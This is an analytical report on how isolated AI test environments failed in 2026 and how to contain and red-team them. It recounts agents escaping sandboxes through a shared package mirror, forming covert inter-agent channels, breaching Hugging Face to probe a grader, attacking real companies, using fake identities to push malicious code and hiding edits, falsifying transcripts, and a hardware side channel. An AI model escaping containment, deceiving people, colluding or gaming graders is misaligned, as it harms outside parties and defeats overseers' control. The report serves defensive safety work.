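The three layers work as well as before. Adding a fourth that the service also bypasses would leave the chance at about 63%, whereas making the bypass ten times rarer would cut it to just under 10%. A team with a month for security work should therefore work on the mirror before adding another barrier.

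The calculation assumes that runs are independent, but in a real evaluation a flaw in a shared service stays open after the first agent finds it, and later agents may learn of it from messages the first one left. Escapes would then come in clusters separated by long gaps. It also assumes that failures are accidents that happen at a steady rate, but an agent may be actively looking for a way out, and the rate can rise sharply with a more capable model.

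Even after 1,000 runs without an escape, the true escape rate could still be as high as about one in 330 runs, at 95% confidence. No realistic number of runs could confirm a rate as low as one in a million. Builders have to justify such a low rate from the environment's design, and that argument depends on the layers of containment failing independently.

### Air gaps, network isolation and their cost

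Strictly speaking, a system with an air gap has no network connection to the outside, so staff carry data in and out on physical media and work at the machines in person. Network isolation leaves the connections in place and uses rules to block traffic. A single wrong setting can therefore undo it, which can't happen with an air gap.

OpenAI uses network isolation rather than an air gap. According to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*, a French news report, OpenAI's researchers still control experiments remotely while the models are offline. An air gap would make remote control impossible, and it would also have prevented the September incident, in which a misconfiguration was enough to let a model out. The restrictions on live web access that Anthropic announced in October 2026 are also network isolation.

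Complete isolation is often considered impractical, perhaps partly because monitoring and some tests need outside connections. OpenAI's October post partly supports this explanation. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company reduced the number of connections after the Hugging Face incident but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Red-teaming agents then found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, and OpenAI applied patches and tightened the restrictions.

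OpenAI had practical reasons to keep some connections that turned out to be dangerous, but they weren't indispensable. A cluster could store its own logs and check logins locally, though staff would have more to maintain. The connections also served the systems around the models. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for the models themselves in training and in "most evaluation", according to Engadget. By 18 November, OpenAI was describing network barriers that cut the entire cluster off from the internet, but such barriers are still rules on connected equipment.

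Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that if a company separated its AI data centres from the internet, its research teams would practically have to move into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He called this a huge overhead and was unsure that the security benefits would justify it for a company acting alone. OpenAI's anonymous security engineer agrees that isolation is hard, because training runs need access to many different resources and tools, but considers sandboxing a tractable problem.

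OpenAI's solution is to cut off the model's internet access but let researchers keep their remote access, so they don't have to move to Iowa. This answers most of Adler's objection, but it leaves a physical connection that the rules must protect. His point about acting alone is also weaker now, because Anthropic restricted its own evaluations two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy.

Adler was talking about whole data centres. Testing a model takes far fewer machines than training one, so a developer could run a few of its most dangerous evaluations on a small air-gapped system close to its researchers. Copying the model's weights to that system would create another opportunity for theft. A central stop command such as OpenAI's Control Room could not reach the system, so someone with authority to end the run would have to be in the building. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a short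 cyber evaluation of an unusually capable model.

### Offline copies of the web

The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that OpenAI gives its models simulated internet environments and a large collection of indexed and cached web content instead of the live internet. The index lets a model search the saved pages much as it would search the web. The models still get browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, but they can communicate only with authorised agents. OpenAI needs a substitute for the live internet because customers use its models to browse websites and run applications, and the models have to learn those skills.

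A store of saved pages is offline only if it never fetches a page on request. Before the July incident, some OpenAI workloads got internet content through WebCache, a centrally controlled service. In May, agents used it to write to outside sites. After the incident, OpenAI limited high-risk workloads to a cached service and allowed other research to fetch live pages only after case-by-case approval. By October, it had removed live internet access for all frontier models during training, according to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

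On 9 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations after finding that Claude models had got around safeguards and acted on real websites, including some run by government agencies. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the restriction was to last until the company could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. Anthropic also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. It updated its web tools to detect and block unsafe behaviour, and says they blocked all of the reported cases in testing. Because Anthropic already knew about those cases, this result is weak evidence of how the tools would handle a new kind of case.

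One case shows the danger of combining practice pages with live access. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an unreleased research model that was supposed to use a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form, which it could do only because it had live access.

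Working offline makes tests less realistic. Playtech notes that saved copies of web pages may not match the current ones, and that a simulation cannot reproduce every condition of the real internet. Actions are harder to copy than text because a saved page preserves what a website displayed, but not the server programs that respond when a visitor logs in, pays or submits a form.

In another Anthropic evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before submitting an online form, but it submitted the form several times by mistake because it expected another confirmation page. To catch that error offline, the testers would need an imitation of the form that responded correctly to each click. They could imitate some websites but not the whole web, so offline tests will mostly catch the kinds of misbehaviour that the testers thought to include.

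Cutting off internet access affects cyber evaluations less, because the target is usually a program inside the test environment. An agent that cannot look up recent documentation or published tools may still score lower, so the test may understate what an attacker could do with the model. Testers can partly correct for this by saving the relevant documentation in advance. The agent also cannot look up the solutions, so a high score is better evidence of skill.

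OpenAI says the rule will last until better safeguards justify broader internet access, but Engadget notes that the company has not explained what those safeguards would be. If a model stays offline throughout research, it may first get access to the live web when employees start using it for everyday work, with less isolation. It would be safer to run a short, closely monitored live test first, limited to websites whose owners have agreed to take part.

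### What outside testers need

Outside testers need controls as strict as the developer's when they test the same model, but they usually have less money and fewer staff. The model often runs on the developer's computers and the testers send it requests over the internet, which rules out a true air gap. Testers can still isolate the agent's sandbox from outside networks by using a separate machine to run the software that passes commands and results between the model and the sandbox. The only outside connection allowed from that machine is to the developer's service. The software needs the same hardening as any other supporting service, because it handles everything the agent produces.

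Before they design the environment, testers also need to learn from the developer how the model performed in the developer's own cyber tests, which barriers it has got past, and which controls the developer uses for similar work. They also need a contact at the developer who can cut off the model's output at any hour. OpenAI has promised to recommend controls for higher-risk tests, but for a model with Critical capability, a developer should go further and require evidence, such as a complete list of what the run can reach, before giving access. Such a list might have exposed the unintended internet access in Irregular's supposedly isolated environment.

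Knowing how a system is designed helps testers judge how its protections work together. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and began learning how it was built. CAISI later found two vulnerabilities, which it at first thought were useless to attackers because of other protections. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time. The project tested a product's security, but people who check a test environment one barrier at a time could also dismiss flaws that are dangerous in combination.

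Many outside testers will struggle to pay for all this. AISI had help from Britain's national cybersecurity authority when it tightened its internet controls, but a small nonprofit may have no such partner. The developer could let testers work inside its own contained environment, which would give them the same layers at little cost. But the developer could then watch the tests and would control their conditions. A facility run by a government or shared by several testing organisations would be more independent, but developers would have to be willing to give it access to unreleased models.

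## How isolated test environments failed in 2026

In 2026 several organisations found that agents in their tests had reached systems the testers believed were unreachable, or had used permitted access against people uninvolved in the test. The best-documented failure, at OpenAI, developed over about three months, and staff had several chances to stop it before agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Early signs at OpenAI

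The earliest known trace dates from 20 April, when an agent wrote a file to OpenAI's package mirror. The mirror was there only to supply software, and OpenAI did not expect agents to leave anything on it.

On 8 May, during training, OpenAI mistakenly gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task. The task referred to documents on Google Drive, which the agent could not open because it had no internet access. After working on the problem for a long time, the agent tried to reach the internet through the mirror and failed. Four days later, an agent in another training run lacked a file it needed, guessed that other agents might have it, and left them a request. Other agents soon found such requests and added their own, which gave agents working on separate tasks a way to communicate.

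By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the mirror, partly by using what they had learned from each other. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the channel and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. The company's incident report mentions no pause in response.

OpenAI therefore had evidence in May against its assumptions that agents in separate sandboxes were isolated from one another and that agents without a direct internet connection were offline. But according to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the channel or understand why it mattered.

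### The alert of 27 June and the restart of 7 July

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator rights over the mirror. The next day, a security monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to the evaluation and saw that the agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and access other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop.

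OpenAI does not explain this advice. One likely reason is that agents in a cyber evaluation are supposed to probe and attack, so an alarming signal looks like normal work once someone traces its source. The responders should have asked whether the system under attack was part of the task. They knew enough on 27 June to see that the mirror was not. OpenAI introduced its 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts, which might have forced a pause, only after the incident.

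The agents kept control of the mirror for another week. They sent it so much traffic that it went down late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage found the takeover on 5 July, nine days after it happened. Agents that sent less traffic might have gone unnoticed for longer.

OpenAI took the mirror offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw they had used. It brought a rebuilt mirror online early on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the rebuild also erased the agents' old messages.

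The decision to resume was unsound because the flaw was not the only problem. The evaluation still contained tasks that no model had ever solved, and the agents still depended on the mirror. Worse, the research model that would drive the attack had trained during the weeks when the channel and the internet access existed, and erasing the messages could not remove what it had learned from that training.

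The new barriers failed within hours. The earliest agents in METR's data started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

### The breach and its discovery

Later on 8 July the agents set up a new channel. Early on 11 July they obtained internal data from Hugging Face, and at 16:07 UTC they ran their first command on its production systems. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access across several of its computing clusters. OpenAI found that, in total, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

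Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. METR suspects some outside process killed them but does not know which. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so neither event was a deliberate response by OpenAI.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion in a post on 16 July and reported "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

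At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts connected with the mirror. The cause was a separate attack in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took full control of a physical or virtual host outside their containers.

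On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of OpenAI's mirror. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably the intruders. It blocked all ExploitGym runs, cut off outbound network access and announced the incident on 21 July. Attribution came nine days after the breach began and depended on evidence that Hugging Face had kept.

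Shutting down the models took even longer. OpenAI reported that all work with the family of research models had ended by 23 July, then found another version still in use and stopped it on 29 July.

OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI did get a timely alert in June, and faster detection helps only if the people who receive the alert stop the run.

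### Unsolvable tasks

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour partly to the evaluation itself. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of them (22%) in any of OpenAI's internal attempts. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the channel, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss any given unsolved task as one that some model had solved.

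Time may explain part of this gap. An agent stops once it solves its task, so one that cannot solve it keeps looking for longer and is more likely to come across the channel. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part the longer they were allowed to work. The company had given some agents far larger reasoning budgets than any customer gets, to measure the most its models could do.

A task that no model has solved may be hard rather than impossible. METR defines an impossible task as one whose target nobody could exploit through the flaw the task names, and cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that this applies to roughly 30–40% of targets. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that no model had solved. Both numbers can be right because OpenAI's grader checked only the final answer, which an agent could get without using the named flaw.

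Testers cannot fix this by dropping every task that models fail, because those tasks would show whether the next model is better. They need other evidence that a task can be solved, such as a reference solution written by a person, and some benchmarks will take a lot of work to check this way. It would take less work to let an agent answer "this task is impossible" and give it credit when that is true.

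### Earlier training that rewarded probing

The agents had also learned to look for ways around obstacles. OpenAI reviewed past training and found cases in which a model got a reward for going outside the limits set for it. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original and copied it into its answer, and the grader gave it a high score.

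In another case, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site. The site had no function for setting the time. The agent searched its environment, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time directly, and it again received a reward. The task was faulty, and training taught the model that exploring beyond its limits was a good way to deal with faults.

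OpenAI measured such behaviour during one of the training runs that produced the research model and found that out-of-bounds probing became more frequent. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes that agents picked up the habit from legitimate teamwork training, in which they had an official tool for working together.

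OpenAI made these measurements itself, by reviewing the models' reasoning with hindsight. They show that the behaviour grew while training rewarded it. This makes the explanation plausible, but it does not establish how much of the July attack would have happened without the rewards.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, but that combination may be less rare than OpenAI suggests. Researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to improvise channels since at least May, and agents from other developers have done the same. Tasks that agents wrongly believed to be impossible also played a part at the AI Security Institute.

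### How many agents took part, and why

Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents used the main channel between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on OpenAI's research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

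OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations, so only a small minority took part in the attack. But of the 533 agents that had been active in the channel for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined quickly. Contact with other agents evidently mattered a great deal, although the agents that found the channel were already searching for a way around their tasks.

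METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. The agents already had a way to generate correct answers, but they worried that the grader would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by the wrong method. Greenblatt's short summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says they developed this universal cheat within four hours. Early accounts, including Fortune's, instead described the motive as stealing the answers to the test, and OpenAI likewise says that agents wanted to find solutions online.

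The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Hugging Face would then have been spared, and OpenAI might have recorded a badly inflated score without realising it.

The two accounts of the motive differ less than they appear to. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. The grader was the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records were for about 30. An AI model classified the agents, and METR did not have time to check its work in detail.

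Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. None told a human. In its search, METR found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Their reasons for not reporting included that it was not their job and that they had nobody to report to. Evaluators could address the second reason by giving every agent a simple way to contact staff.

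Some agents helped other agents for its own sake. They shared discoveries that were of no use in their own tasks, and a few ran experiments that were likely to make their own runs fail so that the group could learn from them. A developer that estimates risk from how a single agent behaves alone will miss this behavior.

The investigation had considerable limits. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the published text. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and say they cannot rule out that it misled them. METR also admits it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, though it stands by its conclusions.

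One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report posted on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The reader wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes. That would be a better standard for serious incidents. Even so, the investigators saw enough to contradict OpenAI's account of the motive, and OpenAI let them publish that finding.

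### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems at three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April.

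All six runs used environments from Irregular, the security company that also tested an OpenAI model in a supposedly isolated environment. Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines were connected to the live internet, and neither company knew. Claude could therefore reach the internet without defeating any barrier.

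The false instruction made the mistake more dangerous, because it gave Claude a reason to treat real systems as props. Three different models were involved, and they dealt with the contrary evidence in different ways:

- In four runs Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company that happened to have the same name. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in every run it carried on.
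- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site for programmers, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, one of them at a security company whose credentials Claude then obtained. Claude had reasoned early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.
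- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description fits the models that believed they were in a simulation, but it fits Opus 4.7 poorly. Anthropic also notes that its newest model behaved best, and warns against concluding much from three isolated cases. The scenarios also differed, so the models did not see the same evidence at the same point.

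The organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs during the runs, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It disclosed another case in September.

Irregular's tests of models from Meta and Google also led to incidents. When several developers hire the same tester, a mistake in one environment can affect all of them, so a developer that finds a fault should tell the tester's other clients.

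### AISI's test with open internet access

The agents at the AI Security Institute (AISI) had permission to be online. AISI was comparing a new practice network with an existing one, using 122 runs across seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer. When somebody publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being careful.

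AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders had taken more than five hours to begin stopping runs. AISI had a much smaller evaluation to stop, but its staff also ended all related runs as soon as they found one malicious action, and left the full investigation until afterwards.

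Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The runs influenced each other, so these counts are not a reliable comparison of the models. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, where later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of the activity that agent started.

The faulty task instructions described earlier were only part of the cause, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI adds that it had not specifically told agents not to exploit the open internet or deceive people. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's reply, reported in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, that its model had accessed the internet in ways the test's instructions prohibited.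 The instructions may have differed between runs, or the two organisations may disagree about what they meant.

### The cases side by side

OpenAI's isolation failed again on 20 September, after it had rebuilt its research environment. The misconfigured name service described earlier gave a research model limited internet access.

| Case | What the operators assumed | What agents could in fact reach | Who noticed first | How long it took |
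|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training runs in May | Agents without a direct connection were offline and separate from each other | The internet, and other agents | An OpenAI team | About the same time as the first confirmed access |
| OpenAI, takeover of the package mirror from 26 June | The run could safely continue after the first alert | Administrator control of the mirror | OpenAI's monitoring tool | One day to the first alert, nine to discovery of the takeover |
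| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | The repairs of 5–6 July had closed the way out | The internet and Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face | Two days until Hugging Face cut off access, nine until OpenAI identified its agents |
| Anthropic with Irregular, from April | The environment had no internet access | The internet and three organisations' systems | Anthropic, in a review of old runs | Roughly three months for the earliest case |
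| AISI, July | Agents would use the internet to download tools | Any public website and the people using it | AISI's general security monitoring | Up to three days |
| Irregular's tests of OpenAI, Meta and Google models | Isolation, in the test of OpenAI's model | The public internet, in that test | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI, 20 September | The name service would not let the model out | Parts of the internet | Unclear | Unclear |

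In most of these cases the operators had some kind of detection system, but few were watching for an agent leaving its task. AISI's alarm came from general monitoring of its systems, and an outage led to the discovery that OpenAI's mirror had been taken over.

### Three kinds of failure and their remedies

At AISI, agents misused access that the testers had deliberately given them. The remedy is to give agents less access and watch how they use it, and AISI committed to both after the incident. Testers should also tell agents explicitly what they may do online. Not every agent will obey, but the instruction is easy to add and makes violations easier to recognise.

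In Anthropic's July cases and OpenAI's September case, the intended rules were adequate but the environments were misconfigured. Someone has to test the connections from inside the environment before the run, and again whenever the set-up changes. When two companies share the work, each may think the other has closed off the network, so their agreement should name the one responsible. Anthropic's experience is also a reason not to tell a model it is offline unless someone has just confirmed it. It is safer to list the systems in the exercise and tell the model to leave everything else alone, because that instruction remains correct even if the network settings are wrong.

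The agents in the Hugging Face incident and the OpenAI model that posted its contest entry in public defeated barriers that were working as their builders intended. Checking the settings would not have revealed flaws that nobody knew about. Repairing each flaw is necessary, but the restart of 7 July showed that a repair may hold only briefly against agents that keep looking for new flaws. Besides independent layers, operators need a rule that ends the run when an agent attacks anything outside its task. They can also limit how long agents keep working on tasks they are failing, though this makes the measurement less complete.

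An incident can have more than one kind of cause. OpenAI had deliberately made the mirror service available, and the agents exploited flaws to escape through it. An operator that stops looking after finding one cause may choose the wrong remedy.

### What nobody has counted

These cases are not enough to estimate reliably how often containment fails. Nobody has published how many runs across the industry finished without incident, and the partial figures differ widely. Anthropic found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found ten in 122, or about one in 12.

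Most of that difference probably reflects what each organisation counted. AISI's figure comes from a single difficult challenge with open internet access. Anthropic searched a large collection of evaluations for runs in which Claude had broken into real systems, so it might not have counted an attempt to deceive someone, which AISI did count. Another developer could not use either figure to predict the results of its own tests.

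Any undetected incidents are missing from the record. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed from April until late July, and the company found it only because OpenAI's announcement had prompted a search. Agents that act conspicuously are also easier to catch, so the unknown incidents may differ in kind from the known ones. Operators cannot always trust their own records either. METR found that about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts it examined contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications it noticed were small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would be harder to detect.

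METR has documented dozens of cases across the major AI companies beyond the well-known ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the findings. The logs would be more useful if companies also published how many runs they had searched and what they had searched for.

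## Testing the containment before relying on it

A list of what an agent can reach describes the environment as its builders understand it. The running environment may be different, as it was in Anthropic's tests with Irregular, so somebody should try to get through a boundary before a dangerous run depends on it.

### Reviews, probes, decoys and attacks

The check that takes the least effort is an expert review. Engineers who did not build the environment read its design, code and settings, and look for untested assumptions. They can spot a fault, such as a package mirror that every run shares, without starting an agent. Even a small review can find a lot. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026, with access to internal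 code, documentation and some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. But reviewers can miss a flaw that only shows up when the software runs, and the documents they read may not match how the machines are set up.

Automated probes are small programs that check the machines by running inside the sandbox and trying things an agent must not be able to do, such as contacting an outside server or opening another run's files. Every such attempt should fail. The probe should also try something the rules permit, which should succeed, because a broken probe fails at everything and would make even a faulty sandbox appear secure. A probe covers only the mistakes its author thought of.

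AI models can search more widely. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026), OpenAI uses models to search its systems for vulnerabilities, configuration errors, excessive permissions and unintended connections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said one of the company's products found 13 security issues on his personal website in about 15 minutes. However, a personal website is a much easier target than a hardened research cluster.

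Before a run, testers should trigger each decoy, such as the canaries that the US agencies suggest, and time how long the alarm takes to reach someone who can act on it. If a decoy raises no alarm during the run, that is only weak reassurance, since the agent may have recognised it or taken a route that bypassed it.

Testers should also rehearse the automatic stop. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, a Spanish-language news report, gives the timing of the escape on 20 September. OpenAI's monitoring detected the model's behaviour in under 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it soon afterwards. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later. A rehearsal might have exposed that fault before a real escape.

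Red-teaming is the most demanding check. The attackers get a goal, such as reaching a server outside the boundary, and choose their own methods. They can combine small flaws that a reviewer or a probe would examine separately.

### Choosing the attackers

Testers can't tell whether an attack failed because the barrier is strong or because the attacker is weak unless the attacker is at least as capable as the model they want to contain. In 2026, agents escaped through previously unknown flaws that a less capable attacker could have missed even after working on the same barriers for weeks.

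Besides skill, the attackers need as much time, computing power and opportunity to cooperate as the real agents will have. It also makes sense to give them some advantages, such as the source code and network settings, because a real agent may discover these itself over a long run.

The new model is often the best attacker, but letting it attack the boundary safely requires a boundary that can already hold it. OpenAI dealt with this by having the attackers work on isolated copies of its infrastructure, according to Diario TI, so that breaking out of a copy would not give them access to the real system. A developer can also test the boundary with the previous model first, then with early versions of the new one.

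OpenAI recommends something similar in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines it published on 28 September. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines call for a safety analysis, followed by repeated attacks using checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training. They also call for attacks on every service the model could reach, including stores of saved web pages.

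Checkpoints are useful because a model gains skill as it trains, so a boundary that contained it at the start of a month may no longer contain it by the end.

Containment needs regular retesting because testers can miss flaws and the environment can change after they finish. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already hardened and red-teamed its research environments that August. The September escape still happened, either because the testers had missed the misconfigured name service or because the mistake appeared after their work ended.

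A full campaign after every software update would cost too much. A developer could instead run the automated probes after each change and before each high-risk run. It could bring back the strongest attackers whenever the design changes or there is a more capable model to evaluate. A repair also counts as a change, as the restart of 7 July showed.

### OpenAI's campaign of September and October 2026

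After the escape of 20 September, OpenAI paused frontier training and had teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents ran on its most capable cyber models, including the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. They had code and configuration details, and their goals were to reach an outside server, cross an internal security boundary, or pass information between environments that were supposed to be separate.

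The campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens (the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes), which is more text than a million novels contain. This total measures effort rather than coverage, since agents can use many tokens going back over the same ideas.

They found weaknesses of several kinds:

- Previously unknown flaws in software and mistakes in configuration. By combining flaws, agents escaped from virtual machines.
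- Ways to move from one internal system to another.
- Paths to the internet through internal services that still had limited outside connections.
- A way for agents in separate virtual machines to exchange test secrets through the hardware they shared, with no network connection between them.

The hardware channel is the most difficult of these for a builder to deal with, because network rules have no effect on it. Putting sensitive runs on separate processors would be one remedy, but it would cost more. Engadget reports that OpenAI's announced response was to add monitoring checks for models trying to coordinate. These checks may catch the behaviour, but they don't remove the channel.

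OpenAI also sent fixes to open-source projects. TechCentral.ie lists the Linux kernel and three projects for running or isolating containers: Moby, gVisor and Kata Containers. Other organisations that build sandboxes from these components also benefit. Not all of this work was done in the autumn, since the Kata security notice dates from February, according to Diario TI.

The best-known discovery was a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix for the root cause since February, before anyone knew that the error created a vulnerability. Corrected versions did not come out until 21 October, so until then an operator who had installed every official release would still have had the flaw.

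OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, eleven days after the escape. It says it has reserved substantial computing power for continuous red-teaming and now includes large-scale attacks of this kind in the safety cases it uses to decide whether training and evaluation can go ahead.

### The claim about routes to the internet

OpenAI said in a post on X on 23 October that the agents found "no route to the internet they could easily exploit while concealing their activity" from the company's monitors. ETV Bharat reproduces the post.

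This claim covers only routes that were both easy to use and possible to hide. A difficult route would not contradict it, and neither would an easy one that set off an alarm. The claim is much narrower than "the agents could not get out", and some of them did reach the internet in the tests through those internal services.

It therefore relies on the monitors, and on someone stopping the run after an alert. In September the monitors raised an alert quickly, but the automatic stop failed. METR and Redwood had also found their way of hiding agents' actions only that summer. OpenAI may well have fixed that weakness since, but a claim about undetected escapes can be no more reliable than the monitoring.

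Containment also has to cover more than routes to the internet. An agent can do damage without going online by taking over an internal system or sending messages to other runs, and the attackers found virtual machine escapes and a channel between agents. The summary on X reports these findings in the same sentence as the phrase about the internet, so OpenAI was not hiding them, but a reader who remembers only that phrase will be too reassured.

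The post on X covers what one set of attackers found in a limited time, and they may have missed something. It does not support TechCentral.ie's claim that OpenAI believes its monitoring currently catches all attempts to bypass security.

The agents found fewer vulnerabilities as the campaign went on, according to Diario TI. This could mean that few were left, or that these models couldn't find the ones that remained. OpenAI expects future models to discover flaws that are unknown today, which is a good reason not to rely on the October result indefinitely.

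### Testing whether a model will try

Red-teaming tests whether a model can escape when told to. Developers can also use decoys differently, to measure how often a model would try to escape without being told.

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI describes a test based on the hardest tasks in ExploitGym. The model was told to develop an attack on its assigned target. The simulated environment also contained decoys resembling parts of the surrounding security infrastructure. If the model got stuck, it could keep working, stop, or target the decoys. OpenAI left its safeguards in observation-only mode so that they did not interfere with the model's actions.

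GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the decoys in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, and it solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it had not just stopped working on them.

Another test, set in ordinary office work, began just after the automatic reviewer had refused one of the model's actions. The model could stop, look for a safer alternative, retry a similar command, or exploit a weak configuration to get around the reviewer. OpenAI counted the last two as failures and reports that Astra never attempted to circumvent the reviewer.

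The difference between the two models in the decoy test is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that training can change this tendency considerably. OpenAI chose tasks that tempt a model to cheat and removed the protections a customer's session has, so the 56% figure does not estimate how often Sol would attack something in normal use. The published results also do not cover the internal research model that did most of the damage in July. The tasks were all cyber tasks, whereas the agent that escaped in September was trying to identify the author of a blog post from clues, and began looking for another way when its search tool returned nothing useful.

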